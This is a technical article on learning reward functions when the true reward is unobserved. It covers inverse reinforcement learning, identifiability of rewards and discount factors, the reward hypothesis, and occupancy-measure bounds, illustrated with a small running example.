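# Formal frameworks for learning reward functions when the true reward is unobserved

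## The decision process and its hidden reward

Reward learning is a family of machine learning methods for working out what a person, an animal or a machine wants from evidence such as its behaviour or its judgements. The methods assume that some reward function describes what the agent wants. This function attaches a number to each thing the agent can do in each situation, and a learner has to infer it because nobody can observe it directly. The usual motive is practical. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as possible, and somebody has to supply the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, for many real tasks, designers struggle to write down a reward that reliably produces the behaviour they intended.

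The oldest branch of the field is inverse reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. When the evidence is comparisons between pieces of behaviour, researchers usually call it preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

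Economists worked on inferring rewards from behaviour before machine learning researchers did. In structural estimation, they observe a series of choices, assume that the chooser was maximising some payoff over time, and estimate that payoff. Models of this kind with a finite set of options are called dynamic discrete choice models, and economists have studied at length whether the data can identify the payoffs. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem to machine learning, citing the economists' work along with studies of why horses switch from trotting to galloping and how bees forage. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), credit him with recognising that the problem is ill-posed because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

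Ng and Russell then characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). This set is large, a difficulty they called degeneracy, so they proposed heuristics for choosing a reward that separates the observed policy from its competitors as sharply as possible. Abbeel and Ng aimed instead to match the expert's performance, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but they proved that its policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under that unknown reward.

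### The model

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods, according to Arora and Doshi (2021), model the observed agent with a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the version that Skalse and colleagues use, an MDP is a tuple (S, A, τ, μ0, R, γ):

- S is a finite set of states, the situations the agent can be in.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- τ gives the transition probabilities: τ(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s.
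- μ0 is the start distribution, the chance of beginning in each state.
- R is the reward function, which attaches a number R(s, a, s′) to the step from s by action a to s′.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that scales down each later reward once per step.

The word "Markov" refers to τ. The chance of landing in s′ depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.

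A policy π gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. A trajectory is an infinite sequence of alternating states and actions, starting with a state, and a trajectory fragment is a finite stretch of one. Terminal states let this definition cover tasks that end. Every action in a terminal state leads back to the same state and earns a reward of 0, so the trajectory formally continues after the task is over.

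The running example is a small process with two ordinary states, s0 and s1, and a terminal state, "end". Every run begins in s0, all actions are deterministic, and γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Next state | True reward | Rival candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | stop | end | 1 | 1 |
| s0 | go | s1 | 0 | 0 |
| s1 | finish | end | 2 | 0.5 |
| s1 | back | s0 | 0 | 0 |

Stopping immediately gives a reward of 1. Going and then finishing gives a reward of 2 one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 after discounting, so under the true reward the agent should go. If "finish" gives a reward of only 0.5, the same route is worth 0.45 and the agent should stop. The two reward functions differ only in the reward for "finish", but a learner who cannot tell them apart does not know which first action is best.

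The definition has one set of actions for all states, so "stop" and "finish" are two names for one action, and "go" and "back" are two names for the other. Neither action does anything in the terminal state. With three states and two actions, a reward function on triples (s, a, s′) is a list of 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 numbers. The table gives four of them, and two are the zeros of the terminal state. The other twelve are rewards for steps that cannot happen, such as stopping in s0 and landing in s1. No trajectory includes these steps, so data from this process cannot provide any information about their rewards.

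### Taking the reward away

Removing R from the tuple leaves an MDP without reward, usually written MDP\R. This is what the learner normally starts with. In the running example, it is the first three columns of the table, so the learner knows that "go" leads to s1 but doesn't know any of the rewards. Some papers assume the learner knows less. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) leaves open whether the learner knows τ, μ0 and γ, but generally requires it to know the states and actions, because a policy maps states to actions.

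Reward appears in three places. The demonstrator acts, or the human judge makes comparisons, according to some reward, and this generates the data. The learning method outputs a reward. Evaluating the resulting behaviour also requires a reward. R_true denotes the reward used to generate the data and evaluate the resulting behaviour, R_hat denotes the learned reward, and R denotes any candidate reward, including those two.

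Using one symbol for the reward that generates preferences and the reward that judges policies assumes that they are the same function. In the synthetic-data experiments in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), the ground-truth reward generates the preferences, stays hidden during learning, and then scores the policies that are optimal under the learned reward. In the experiments with human preferences, the ground-truth reward still scores the policies, but the preferences come from whatever motivated the people who gave them, so whether one function can fill both roles depends on those people.

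How closely R_hat has to match R_true also depends on what R_hat is used for. Skalse and Abate observe that if the goal is only to imitate a demonstrator, the inferred reward can misdescribe the demonstrator's intentions as long as it helps the imitation. If the goal is to learn what the demonstrator prefers, the inferred reward has to describe those preferences accurately.

### Who sees what

In many applications, nobody observes R_true. Biologists have used inverse reinforcement learning to understand animal behaviour, but they cannot check the inferred reward against a directly observed one. The same is true when the data are people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer. In these cases the reward is an assumption, and it comes with others. Skalse and Abate list the usual ones: a reward function can represent the agent's preferences, the agent's behaviour has the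 form of a policy, and an MDP can model its environment. The first of these can fail, and they have elsewhere given examples of natural preferences that no reward function expresses.

In a second group of set-ups the demonstrator has access to the reward and the learner does not. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game between a human and a robot in which the human's reward function determines the payoff of both, while the robot does not know at first what that function is. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the demonstrator less. Their acting agent receives a reward after each action and has to discover by experience how to act well, as a film-goer might try several genres before settling on thrillers. A second party watches the states and actions, never sees a reward, and tries to infer the reward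 function. (They call the acting agent the "learner" and the watching party the "predictor". Here "learner" always means the party that infers the reward.)

The difference affects what an observer infers from the behaviour. In the running example, an agent that has not yet tried "finish" may well stop in s0 and collect the reward of 1 for a while. An observer who assumes that the agent already acts optimally would conclude that "finish" yields little reward, as it does under the rival candidate.

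In set-ups between these cases, the learner itself gets a reward reading on only some steps, for instance when a person is available to give a score. A single accurate reading of "finish" would be enough to decide between 2 and 0.5.

### States, actions or transitions

Authors differ on what a reward may depend on. Ng and Russell use rewards that depend only on the state, while Cao and colleagues use rewards that depend on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the whole transition, including the next state.

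For someone who already has the reward and only wants to plan, the choice is mostly bookkeeping. One can average any transition reward over the possible next states:

R̄(s, a) = Σ over s′ of τ(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′)

Every policy has the same expected return under R̄ as under the original R. Reducing the reward to a function of the state alone takes more work. In the running example, "stop" and "go" give different rewards in the same state, so no reward defined only on s0 and s1 can reproduce the table. The modeller would have to add a state between s0 and the end and give it a reward of 1/0.9 instead of 1, to offset the discount from arriving a step later.

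When the reward is unknown, the choice of domain matters. Skalse and colleagues note that a learner may have no data about such extra states. Adopting a narrower domain then means assuming that the hidden reward ignores the next state or the action, an assumption that may be false.

Skalse and Abate stress a further limit of the averaging trick: R and R̄ are equivalent only for one particular set of transition probabilities. In a variant of the running example, "go" reaches s1 half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in s0. Suppose one reward gives 0 for "go" either way, and another gives +1 for arriving and −1 for staying put. Both average to 0, so every policy has the same value under both. If the chance of arriving rises to 0.9, the first reward still averages 0, but the second averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A learner that had settled on the wrong reward would have lost nothing in the old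 process but could perform badly in the new one.

This kind of change, which alters how a reward depends on the next state but keeps its mean for each state and action, is called a successor redistribution. It is possible only when rewards are defined on transitions, because a reward defined on state-action pairs doesn't depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that some data therefore identify a state-action reward uniquely but would leave a transition reward ambiguous. A uniqueness theorem for state-action rewards and an ambiguity theorem for transition rewards can thus both be correct about the same kind of data. If each step draws its reward at random from a distribution, the reward is more ambiguous still, since most of the quantities in the theory depend only on the mean of that distribution.

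Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let the reward depend on the time step as well, and keep all rewards between 0 and 1. (The running example fits that range once one halves every reward, which changes no ranking of policies.) The conventions of the main recent works are easy to confuse:

| Work | Reward depends on | True reward | Learned reward | Treatment of time |
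|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | state, action, next state | R* | R′ | unending, γ below 1 |
| Skalse and Abate | state, action, next state | R* | R_H | unending, γ below 1 |
| Knox and colleagues | state, action, next state | r | r̂ | terminal states, mostly γ = 1 |
| Lazzati and Metelli | state, action, time step | r* | r̃ | fixed number of steps, no discounting |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | state, action | R* | R_t, one per step | one finite episode, γ = 1 |

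### From reward to data

To infer a reward function from data, a learner needs an assumption about how rewards give rise to data. Skalse and colleagues express this assumption as a function f, the data model, which maps a reward function to the data it would produce. The data could take several forms: an optimal policy, an ordering of all trajectories from worst to best, or the probability, for each pair of trajectories, that a person prefers one to the other. The learner has f and observes f(R_true), but does not observe R_true itself.

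This describes the limit of infinite data. In practice the learner sees a finite sample of demonstrations or comparisons, and f(R_true) is the distribution it could infer if the sample grew without bound. In that limit, a sensible method should arrive at some R_hat with f(R_hat) = f(R_true). The data cannot distinguish between rewards that satisfy this equation. The set of all such rewards is the feasible set, and if it contains anything besides R_true, the reward is only partially identifiable.

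Suppose, in the running example, that f returns the optimal policy and that the learner knows every reward except x, the reward for "finish". The learner observes an agent that goes in s0 and finishes in s1. Going beats stopping when 0.9x > 1, or x > 1.11 approximately, and for all such x finishing also beats going back. The observation therefore rules out the rival candidate, in which x is 0.5. It does not establish that x is 2, because 3 or 3,000 would produce the same policy, and watching the agent for longer would not narrow the range.

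Lazzati and Metelli start from the feasible sets instead of from a function. They define feedback as any statement about the true reward that translates into a constraint on it, such as "this policy is optimal", "this trajectory is no better than that one" or "this step is worth 80 per cent of that whole trajectory". Each statement has its own feasible set, and a learner with several statements takes the intersection. Suppose a person adds that going, coming back, going again and only then finishing would still be better than stopping at once. The reward for "finish" now arrives after three steps, so 0.9³ × x must be at least 1, and x must be at least about 1.37. This rules out x = 1.2, which the demonstration allowed, but leaves 2 and 3,000 as candidates.

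With all 18 numbers unknown, listing the feasible set is impractical, so it is easier to describe the changes to a reward that leave the data unchanged. Skalse and colleagues say that f determines R up to a set of transformations T when, for any two rewards R1 and R2, f(R1) = f(R2) if and only if some transformation in T turns R1 into R2. Every transformation in T must therefore leave the data unchanged, and T must relate every pair of rewards that produce the same data. For example, the optimal policy does not determine the reward up to multiplication by a positive number. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the optimal policy, but raising only "finish" from 2 to 3 also leaves it unchanged, and no multiplication has that effect on the rewards. The definition does hold for a learner that can read the exact reward of every step that can occur, whose data determine R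 up to arbitrary changes on the twelve impossible steps. T generally depends on τ, μ0 and γ as well as f, so a result about one process need not apply to another.

A well-known problem case is the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so it is consistent with any behaviour. A data model that returns "an" optimal policy is then not properly a function, and the idea of two rewards fitting the same data is no longer well defined. In the running example, the zero reward shares an optimal policy with R_true (go, then finish) and one with the rival candidate (stop in s0, go back from s1). But R_true and the rival have no optimal policy in common, so the three cannot be sorted into groups of rewards that look alike.

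Skalse and colleagues address this by assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with some positive probability. Any action the demonstrator never takes must then be worse than the ones it does take, so a demonstrator that never stops in s0 rules out the zero reward. They concede that the assumption may be demanding, but argue that its failure does little harm if the learner's aim is a good policy, because the learned reward will at least not make a bad action optimal. Lazzati and Metelli require only that the observed policy achieve the best possible return, so their feasible set includes the zero reward along with every other reward that fits. This approach is more cautious but leaves the learner more uncertain about the reward.

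All of this assumes that f is correct. Skalse and Abate study the general case, in which a function g produces the data but the learner interprets them through a different function f, and so looks for an R_hat with f(R_hat) = g(R_true). They find that even mild errors about γ or τ can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The running example illustrates the problem with a larger error in γ. If the demonstrator has the true reward but discounts at 0.4 instead of 0.9, going and finishing is worth only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to it, so it stops in s0, though it would finish if it were in s1. A learner who assumes γ = 0.9 infers from this policy that the reward for finishing is between 0.9 and 1.11, when it is 2. Acting on that estimate with its own discount factor, the learner also stops, and collects 1 when 1.8 was available. The learner cannot detect the mistake from the data, because the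 observed policy is exactly what f predicts for a reward in that range.

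## Discounted return and what it assumes

Comparing 1.8 with 1 in the running example required a rule for turning a stream of rewards into one number. That number is the return, G. For a trajectory, Skalse and colleagues define it as

G = Σ over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t · R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. The return of a trajectory fragment is the same sum, with t counting from the fragment's first step and stopping at its last.

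With finitely many states and actions, some number M bounds the size of every reward. If γ is below 1, the infinite sum cannot exceed M/(1 − γ), which is 2/0.1 = 20 in the running example. Skalse and colleagues work in this setting, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) calls the dominant one in both structural estimation and reinforcement learning.

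A task with a fixed number of steps needs no discounting, because a finite sum of bounded terms is finite. Lazzati and Metelli use fixed-length tasks. Knox and colleagues mostly set γ to 1 as well, but their tasks can vary in length and end in a terminal state. A run that never ends may have an infinite return or a running total that never converges, so a policy is guaranteed a finite expected return only if it ends the task with probability 1.

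The choice affects what counts as good behaviour. If the running example allows only one step, "stop" earns 1 and "go" earns nothing, so the agent should stop. With two steps and no discounting, going and finishing earns 2, so the agent should go. The best action in s0 therefore depends on how many steps remain, and a policy for a fixed-length task has to take the time step into account. With an unending horizon and a constant γ, the agent faces the same problem each time it returns to s0, so one rule per state is enough.

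### What γ and a constant do to behaviour

Under the true reward, going and then finishing returns 2γ, stopping returns 1, and looping between s0 and s1 forever returns 0. An agent should therefore stop if γ is below 0.5, and go and then finish if γ is above 0.5.

Adding 1 to every reward the agent can earn before termination makes looping forever optimal, with a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Subtracting 1 instead makes it optimal to terminate immediately.

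| Added to each reward before termination | "Stop" | "Go", then "finish" | Loop forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.1 | −10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| +1 | 2 | 3.7 | 10 |

Long runs receive the constant more times than short ones, so it rewards staying in the task if it is positive and penalizes staying if it is negative. In this process, a bonus of just over 0.22 per step is enough to make looping optimal.

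If every run had the same length, the extra 1 per step would raise every return by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking also stays the same if the extra 1 continues forever after termination: stopping then returns 11, going and finishing 11.8, and looping 10. But by convention terminal states give no reward, so the extra 1 ends at termination, and zero has a fixed meaning as the reward the agent receives once it has finished. A learned reward that is right except for a constant can therefore produce a system that never finishes its task, and comparisons between equally long pieces of behaviour cannot reveal the error.

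### The discount factor as a second unknown

Now suppose the learner knows neither γ nor x, the reward for "finish", and sees the agent go and then finish. Going beats stopping when γx exceeds 1, and whenever that holds, finishing also beats going back, so the observation constrains only the product γx. An agent with γ = 0.9 and x = 2 values the delayed reward at 1.8, and so does a very impatient agent with γ = 0.1 and x = 18. The discount factor also doesn't have to reflect impatience. An agent that doesn't discount at all, but believes each step has a one in ten chance of ending the process without further reward, ranks its options exactly as an agent with γ = 0.9 does.

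Economists usually have richer data than a single optimal policy. In their models, a random shock that only the agent sees affects the value of each option. People in the same state therefore choose differently, and the observer can record how often they choose each option. Even these frequencies do not identify the discount factor. Rust proved a version of this in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar proved in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) that, for any discount factor, some rewards reproduce the observed choices exactly. Once the analyst fixes the reward of one reference action in each state, those rewards are unique for each discount factor.

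With a reward function that Rawat and Rust call trivial, the predicted choices are the same for every discount factor. The function sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. If people in s0 go 80 per cent of the time, "go" gets log 0.8, about −0.22, and "stop" gets log 0.2, about −1.61. With the shocks these models usually assume, the value of s0 is then log(0.8 + 0.2) = 0, and every other state also has value zero because its choice probabilities sum to 1. The discount factor has no effect on the predicted choices because it multiplies a future value of zero.

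Researchers often just pick a plausible value for γ, such as 0.95, according to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018). To estimate γ instead, they need variation that changes the agent's future without changing its present. Magnac and Thesmar's condition for such variation to be enough is that the analyst knows of two states that differ in what the agent can expect later but share the same "current value" for some action. The current value compares taking the action now and the reference action next with taking the reference action both times, choosing optimally afterwards in either case. The difference in choices between the two states is then proportional to γ, and one division recovers it. In Abbring and Daljord's numerical illustration, the log odds of choosing the action differ by 0.04 and the relevant future value by about 0.129,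 so γ is 0.04/0.129, or 0.31.

Abbring and Daljord object that in a real application hardly anyone could say whether two such plans have equal value. Applied researchers usually have in mind the simpler assumption that the immediate reward is the same in both states. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, patients with drug insurance pay 25 per cent of the price until their yearly spending reaches $2,510, and then the full price. A drug presumably does a patient as much good at $1,000 of spending as at $2,400, so if patients cut back as they approach the threshold, they must be looking ahead.

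This assumption is easier to defend, but Abbring and Daljord prove that it generally leaves several possible discount factors, though only finitely many if we exclude values near 1. The same numbers that gave 0.31 now fit both 0.34 and 0.95, because the agent may care little about a future with high stakes or care a lot about a future with low stakes.

The solution for γ is unique in optimal stopping problems, given sufficient variation in the future. The running example is an optimal stopping problem because "stop" and "finish" are a single action that ends the run from either state. A learner could solve for γ if it knew the reward for ending in each state, knew that "go" and "back" give the same reward, and observed the choice frequencies of an agent whose shocks have a known distribution. The two states would also have to differ in value. But the reward for "finish" is what the learner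 is trying to find out.

Stronger assumptions about the reward can replace this kind of variation. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) identify the discount factor when the payoff function has a known form with a limited number of parameters. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) contrasts this result with the case where the payoff can take any form, which leaves several solutions. Identification depends just as much on the assumed distribution of the shocks. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang in which every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits once the analyst stops assuming a particular distribution. Better data can also resolve the ambiguity, and Rawat and Rust report a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors.

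There may also be no single γ to find. Abbring and Daljord cite a review by Frederick and colleagues in which data often contradict constant discounting and support present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies a model with two unknowns, an ordinary discount factor and a factor that scales down all future rewards relative to immediate ones. Its three-period case assumes that an action has the same immediate reward in two particular states. Applying this assumption to the second period gives an equation in which the two factors appear only as a product, and applying it to the first period as well gives another equation.

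### Whether wants fit a discounted sum

All of this assumes that some reward function, summed over time, captures what the person wants. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton states it as the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends on the current step and not on earlier history. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories, and they found inexpressible tasks of all three types. A reward expresses a task if the resulting values or returns respect the designer's requirements.

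Some failures involve states the agent never reaches. Suppose Alice accepts only the policy that stops in s0 and would finish if it were in s1, and rejects the one that stops in s0 but would go back if it were in s1. Both policies stop immediately, so they earn the same return under every reward function, and no reward function can make one better than the other.

The other kind is more troubling. Suppose two states each offer actions 1 and 2, the actions do not affect which states the agent visits, and Alice wants the agent to take a different action in each state. She doesn't mind which action goes with which state. A policy's value is then the sum of a contribution from each state. The two acceptable policies have the same combined value as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair uses every action once in every state. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both be better than both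 of the others. The sensible instruction "always move in the same direction" fails in a similar way on a grid whose states record only position. Someone who fits a reward to agents that obey it, some always heading left and others always up, could end up with a reward under which zigzagging is just as good.

Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists. For sets of acceptable policies, it computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action, and uses linear programming to search for a reward that separates the two groups. They ran it on random tasks in small processes, typically with four states and three actions, and found that some tasks were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried. The share of expressible tasks fell as the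 acceptable policies became less alike. Some tasks remain inexpressible even when Alice can choose the discount factor. She can also express some tasks in each of two environments separately but not with one reward for both, which is a problem for learning a reward in one environment and using it in another.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked instead what preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories, and require the four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used for expected utility:

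- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: whoever ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

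These axioms guarantee a utility u for whole histories. One can already call the change in u at each step a reward, but that reward may depend on everything that happened before. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Written in terms of u, it requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories A and B scales the difference between them by a factor that depends only on t:

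u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

In the running example, finishing from s1 is worth 2 more than doing nothing, and putting "go" before both reduces the gap to 1.8. Someone with these preferences should be indifferent between two lotteries that each have an expected utility of 18/19. The first gives "go, finish" with probability 10/19 and doing nothing otherwise. The second gives "go" alone with probability 10/19 and an immediate "finish" otherwise.

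Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r, and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step t, such that u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h) for any history h, where the empty history has utility 0. Because the discount can vary from step to step, the theorem covers unending, episodic and undiscounted tasks. It also determines the reward far more narrowly than choice data do, since r is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Preferences over lotteries among histories of every length fix both the discount and the additive constant, but a person acting in one particular process reveals only a small part of those preferences.

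The counterexamples break different assumptions. Alice's preference about a state the agent never reaches breaks an assumption that precedes the axioms, that policies producing the same histories are equally good. Few people will mind being unable to express such a preference. Her demand for different actions in the two states breaks the fifth axiom, since the better action in one state depends on what the agent did in the other. Bowling and colleagues point to later work by Abel and co-authors that repairs such cases by constructing a richer state. On the grid, the state could record the agent's first direction. That works for a designer who knows what to record, but a learner that gets its states from someone else may not have the necessary information.

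Constraints are harder to accommodate. Suppose a person wants as much output as possible, provided that the expected number of accidents is at most 0.5. Plan A yields 1 unit and no accidents, and plan B yields 3 units and one accident, so the person prefers A. If each plan instead has a 50% chance of being replaced by doing nothing, which yields no output and no accidents, B has 0.5 expected accidents and 1.5 expected units, against 0.5 expected units for A, so the person prefers B. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives can fall outside the hypothesis. An aversion to variable returns causes a different problem, because an agent that has just received a high reward by luck may want a low one next to offset it. This violates the fifth axiom, but including past rewards in the state removes the violation.

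Rejecting an axiom can also be reasonable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the axioms exclude goals that a person cannot compare, or cannot trade off at any exchange rate. Several reward functions used together can express more than one can, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can characterise any set of deterministic policies, including Alice's. Another option is to specify goals in linear temporal logic, using conditions such as "eventually reach this state". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that Markov rewards and linear temporal logic can each express some orderings of policies that the other cannot.

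The most familiar objection is that people's choices depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model, as experiments by Kahneman, Tversky and others found. Bowling and colleagues answer that goals are distinct from how people behave in pursuing them, and that their theorem concerns goals that someone can express rationally. This defends the theorem but is little help to a reward learner, whose only evidence is people's behaviour and judgements. When these violate an axiom, the learner has to decide whether the person made a mistake or wants something that no reward function can express.

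## The value of a policy under a reward nobody can read

A return scores a single trajectory. A policy can produce many trajectories, because its choices and the transitions may both be random, so its score is an average of returns. Reward learning uses three such averages, and each depends on a reward R as well as on the policy π:

- The state value V_R^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π.
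- The action value Q_R^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows π afterwards.
- The policy value J_R(π) is the average of V_R^π over the start distribution.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) omits the reward R from its notation for a policy's value, as is usual when there is only one reward. With several candidate rewards, the notation has to show which one was used, so *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) writes the reward as a subscript.

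State and action values determine each other through the Bellman equations:

Q_R^π(s, a) = Σ over s′ of τ(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V_R^π(s′)]

V_R^π(s) = Σ over a of π(a | s) · Q_R^π(s, a)

Suppose a policy stops in s0 but would finish if it were in s1. Under the true reward, s0 has value 1 and s1 has value 2, so the action value of "go" in s0 is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, even though the policy never chooses it. Under the rival candidate, the action value of "go" is only 0.45. If the policy would instead go back from s1, the action value of "go" under the true reward falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The action value of a fixed policy therefore depends on that policy's later mistakes, whereas Q* assumes optimal behaviour after the first action.

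### Visits times rewards

To compute J, one can add up rewards step by step, or count how often the policy takes each action in each state and multiply the counts by the rewards. The discounted count is the occupancy measure:

d_π(s, a) = Σ over t of γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

At step t, the expected reward is the sum over all pairs (s, a) of the probability of that pair times R̄(s, a), the reward averaged over next states. Multiplying by γ^t, adding up over t and swapping the two sums gives

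J_R(π) = Σ over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) · R̄(s, a)

This is the inner product of two lists of numbers. For the two sensible plans in the running example, the lists are:

| State and action | Visits, "stop" | Visits, "go" then "finish" | True reward | Rival candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s0, go | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s1, finish | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 |
| s1, back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
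| end, either action | 9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

Stopping is worth 1 × 1 = 1 under both rewards. Going and finishing is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under the true reward and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 under the rival. Each column of visits adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10, because step t contributes γ^t whatever the agent does. Chi and colleagues multiply the occupancy measure by 1 − γ, which turns it into a probability distribution.

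Of the two factors in a policy's value, visits and reward, only the reward is hidden. The two columns of visits depend only on π, τ, μ0 and γ, so we can fill them in without knowing any reward. A learner that doesn't know τ can still estimate them by watching the policy run.

Policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward. This is why no reward could satisfy Alice, who cared what the agent would do in a state it never reached. In the states a policy does reach, its occupancy measure determines its behaviour, because dividing the visits to (s, a) by all visits to s gives π(a | s).

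J is also linear in the reward. Doubling a reward doubles the value of every policy, and a policy's value under the sum of two rewards is the sum of its values under each. A policy's average value over several possible rewards therefore equals its value under the average reward. J is not linear in the transition probabilities, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) stresses. Suppose "go" reaches s1 with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in s0. A policy that repeats "go" until it reaches s1 and then finishes is worth 0 at p = 0 and 1.8 at p = 1. At p = 0.5 it is worth about 1.64, whereas linearity would give 0.9.

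J is also not linear in the probabilities with which a policy chooses its actions. Suppose an agent tosses a coin once, before the run, to decide whether to loop forever or to go and then finish. This averages the occupancy measures of the two policies, so the agent gets the average of 0 and 1.8, which is 0.9. An agent that always goes in s0 but tosses a new coin each time it reaches s1 does not average them, and gets about 1.51 because it eventually finishes.

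### Matching an expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng use this linearity. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. In driving, one feature might indicate whether the car has just hit another car, and another whether it is in the middle lane. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

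Let c(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature under π. Then J_R(π) = w · c(π), and for an expert π_E and a learner's policy π,

|J_R(π_E) − J_R(π)| = |w · (c(π_E) − c(π))| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖c(π_E) − c(π)‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since ‖w‖₂ is at most 1 under Abbeel and Ng's assumption, a policy whose feature counts are within ε of the expert's is within ε of the expert's value, whatever the weights are.

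The two features in the running example can be "stop" and "finish", since features of actions work as well as features of states. An expert that always goes and finishes has counts (0, 0.9). A learner that stops in one run out of ten has counts (0.1, 0.81), at a distance of about 0.13. Under the true weights (1, 2), the learner earns 1.72 and the expert earns 1.8. Under the rival weights (1, 0.5), the learner earns 0.505 and the expert earns 0.45. Both weight vectors have length greater than 1, so the bound is the distance multiplied by that length, which is 0.30 for the true weights and 0.15 for the rival weights. The actual gaps, 0.08 and 0.055, are well within these bounds.

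To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. Each round, it finds the weights that maximize the expert's smallest lead over the policies collected so far, computes an optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. Once no weights give the expert a lead of more than ε over every collected policy, some mixture of those policies has feature counts within ε of the expert's. The mixture selects one policy at random before the run and follows it throughout. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of features k and to the square of 1/((1 − γ)ε).

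The learner must also estimate the expert's counts from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that the following number of trajectories is enough for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The paper's grid-world experiments use 64 features and γ = 0.99. With those settings, the bound comes to about 10 million trajectories for an error of 1 on values of up to 100 and a 5% chance of failure. That many trajectories is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the bound grows quickly as γ approaches 1.

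The guarantee is relative to the expert, so copying a poor expert's feature counts gives a poor policy. It also depends on having the right features. If the only feature is "this action ends the run", stopping has a count of 1 and going and then finishing has a count of 0.9, although the true values of the two plans differ by 0.8. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features fail to capture in any state.

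### Small errors everywhere

Suppose now that a learner has an estimate R_hat, and that it differs from R_true by at most ε for every state and action. For any policy, the two values differ by

|J_R_hat(π) − J_R_true(π)| ≤ Σ over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) · ε = ε/(1 − γ)

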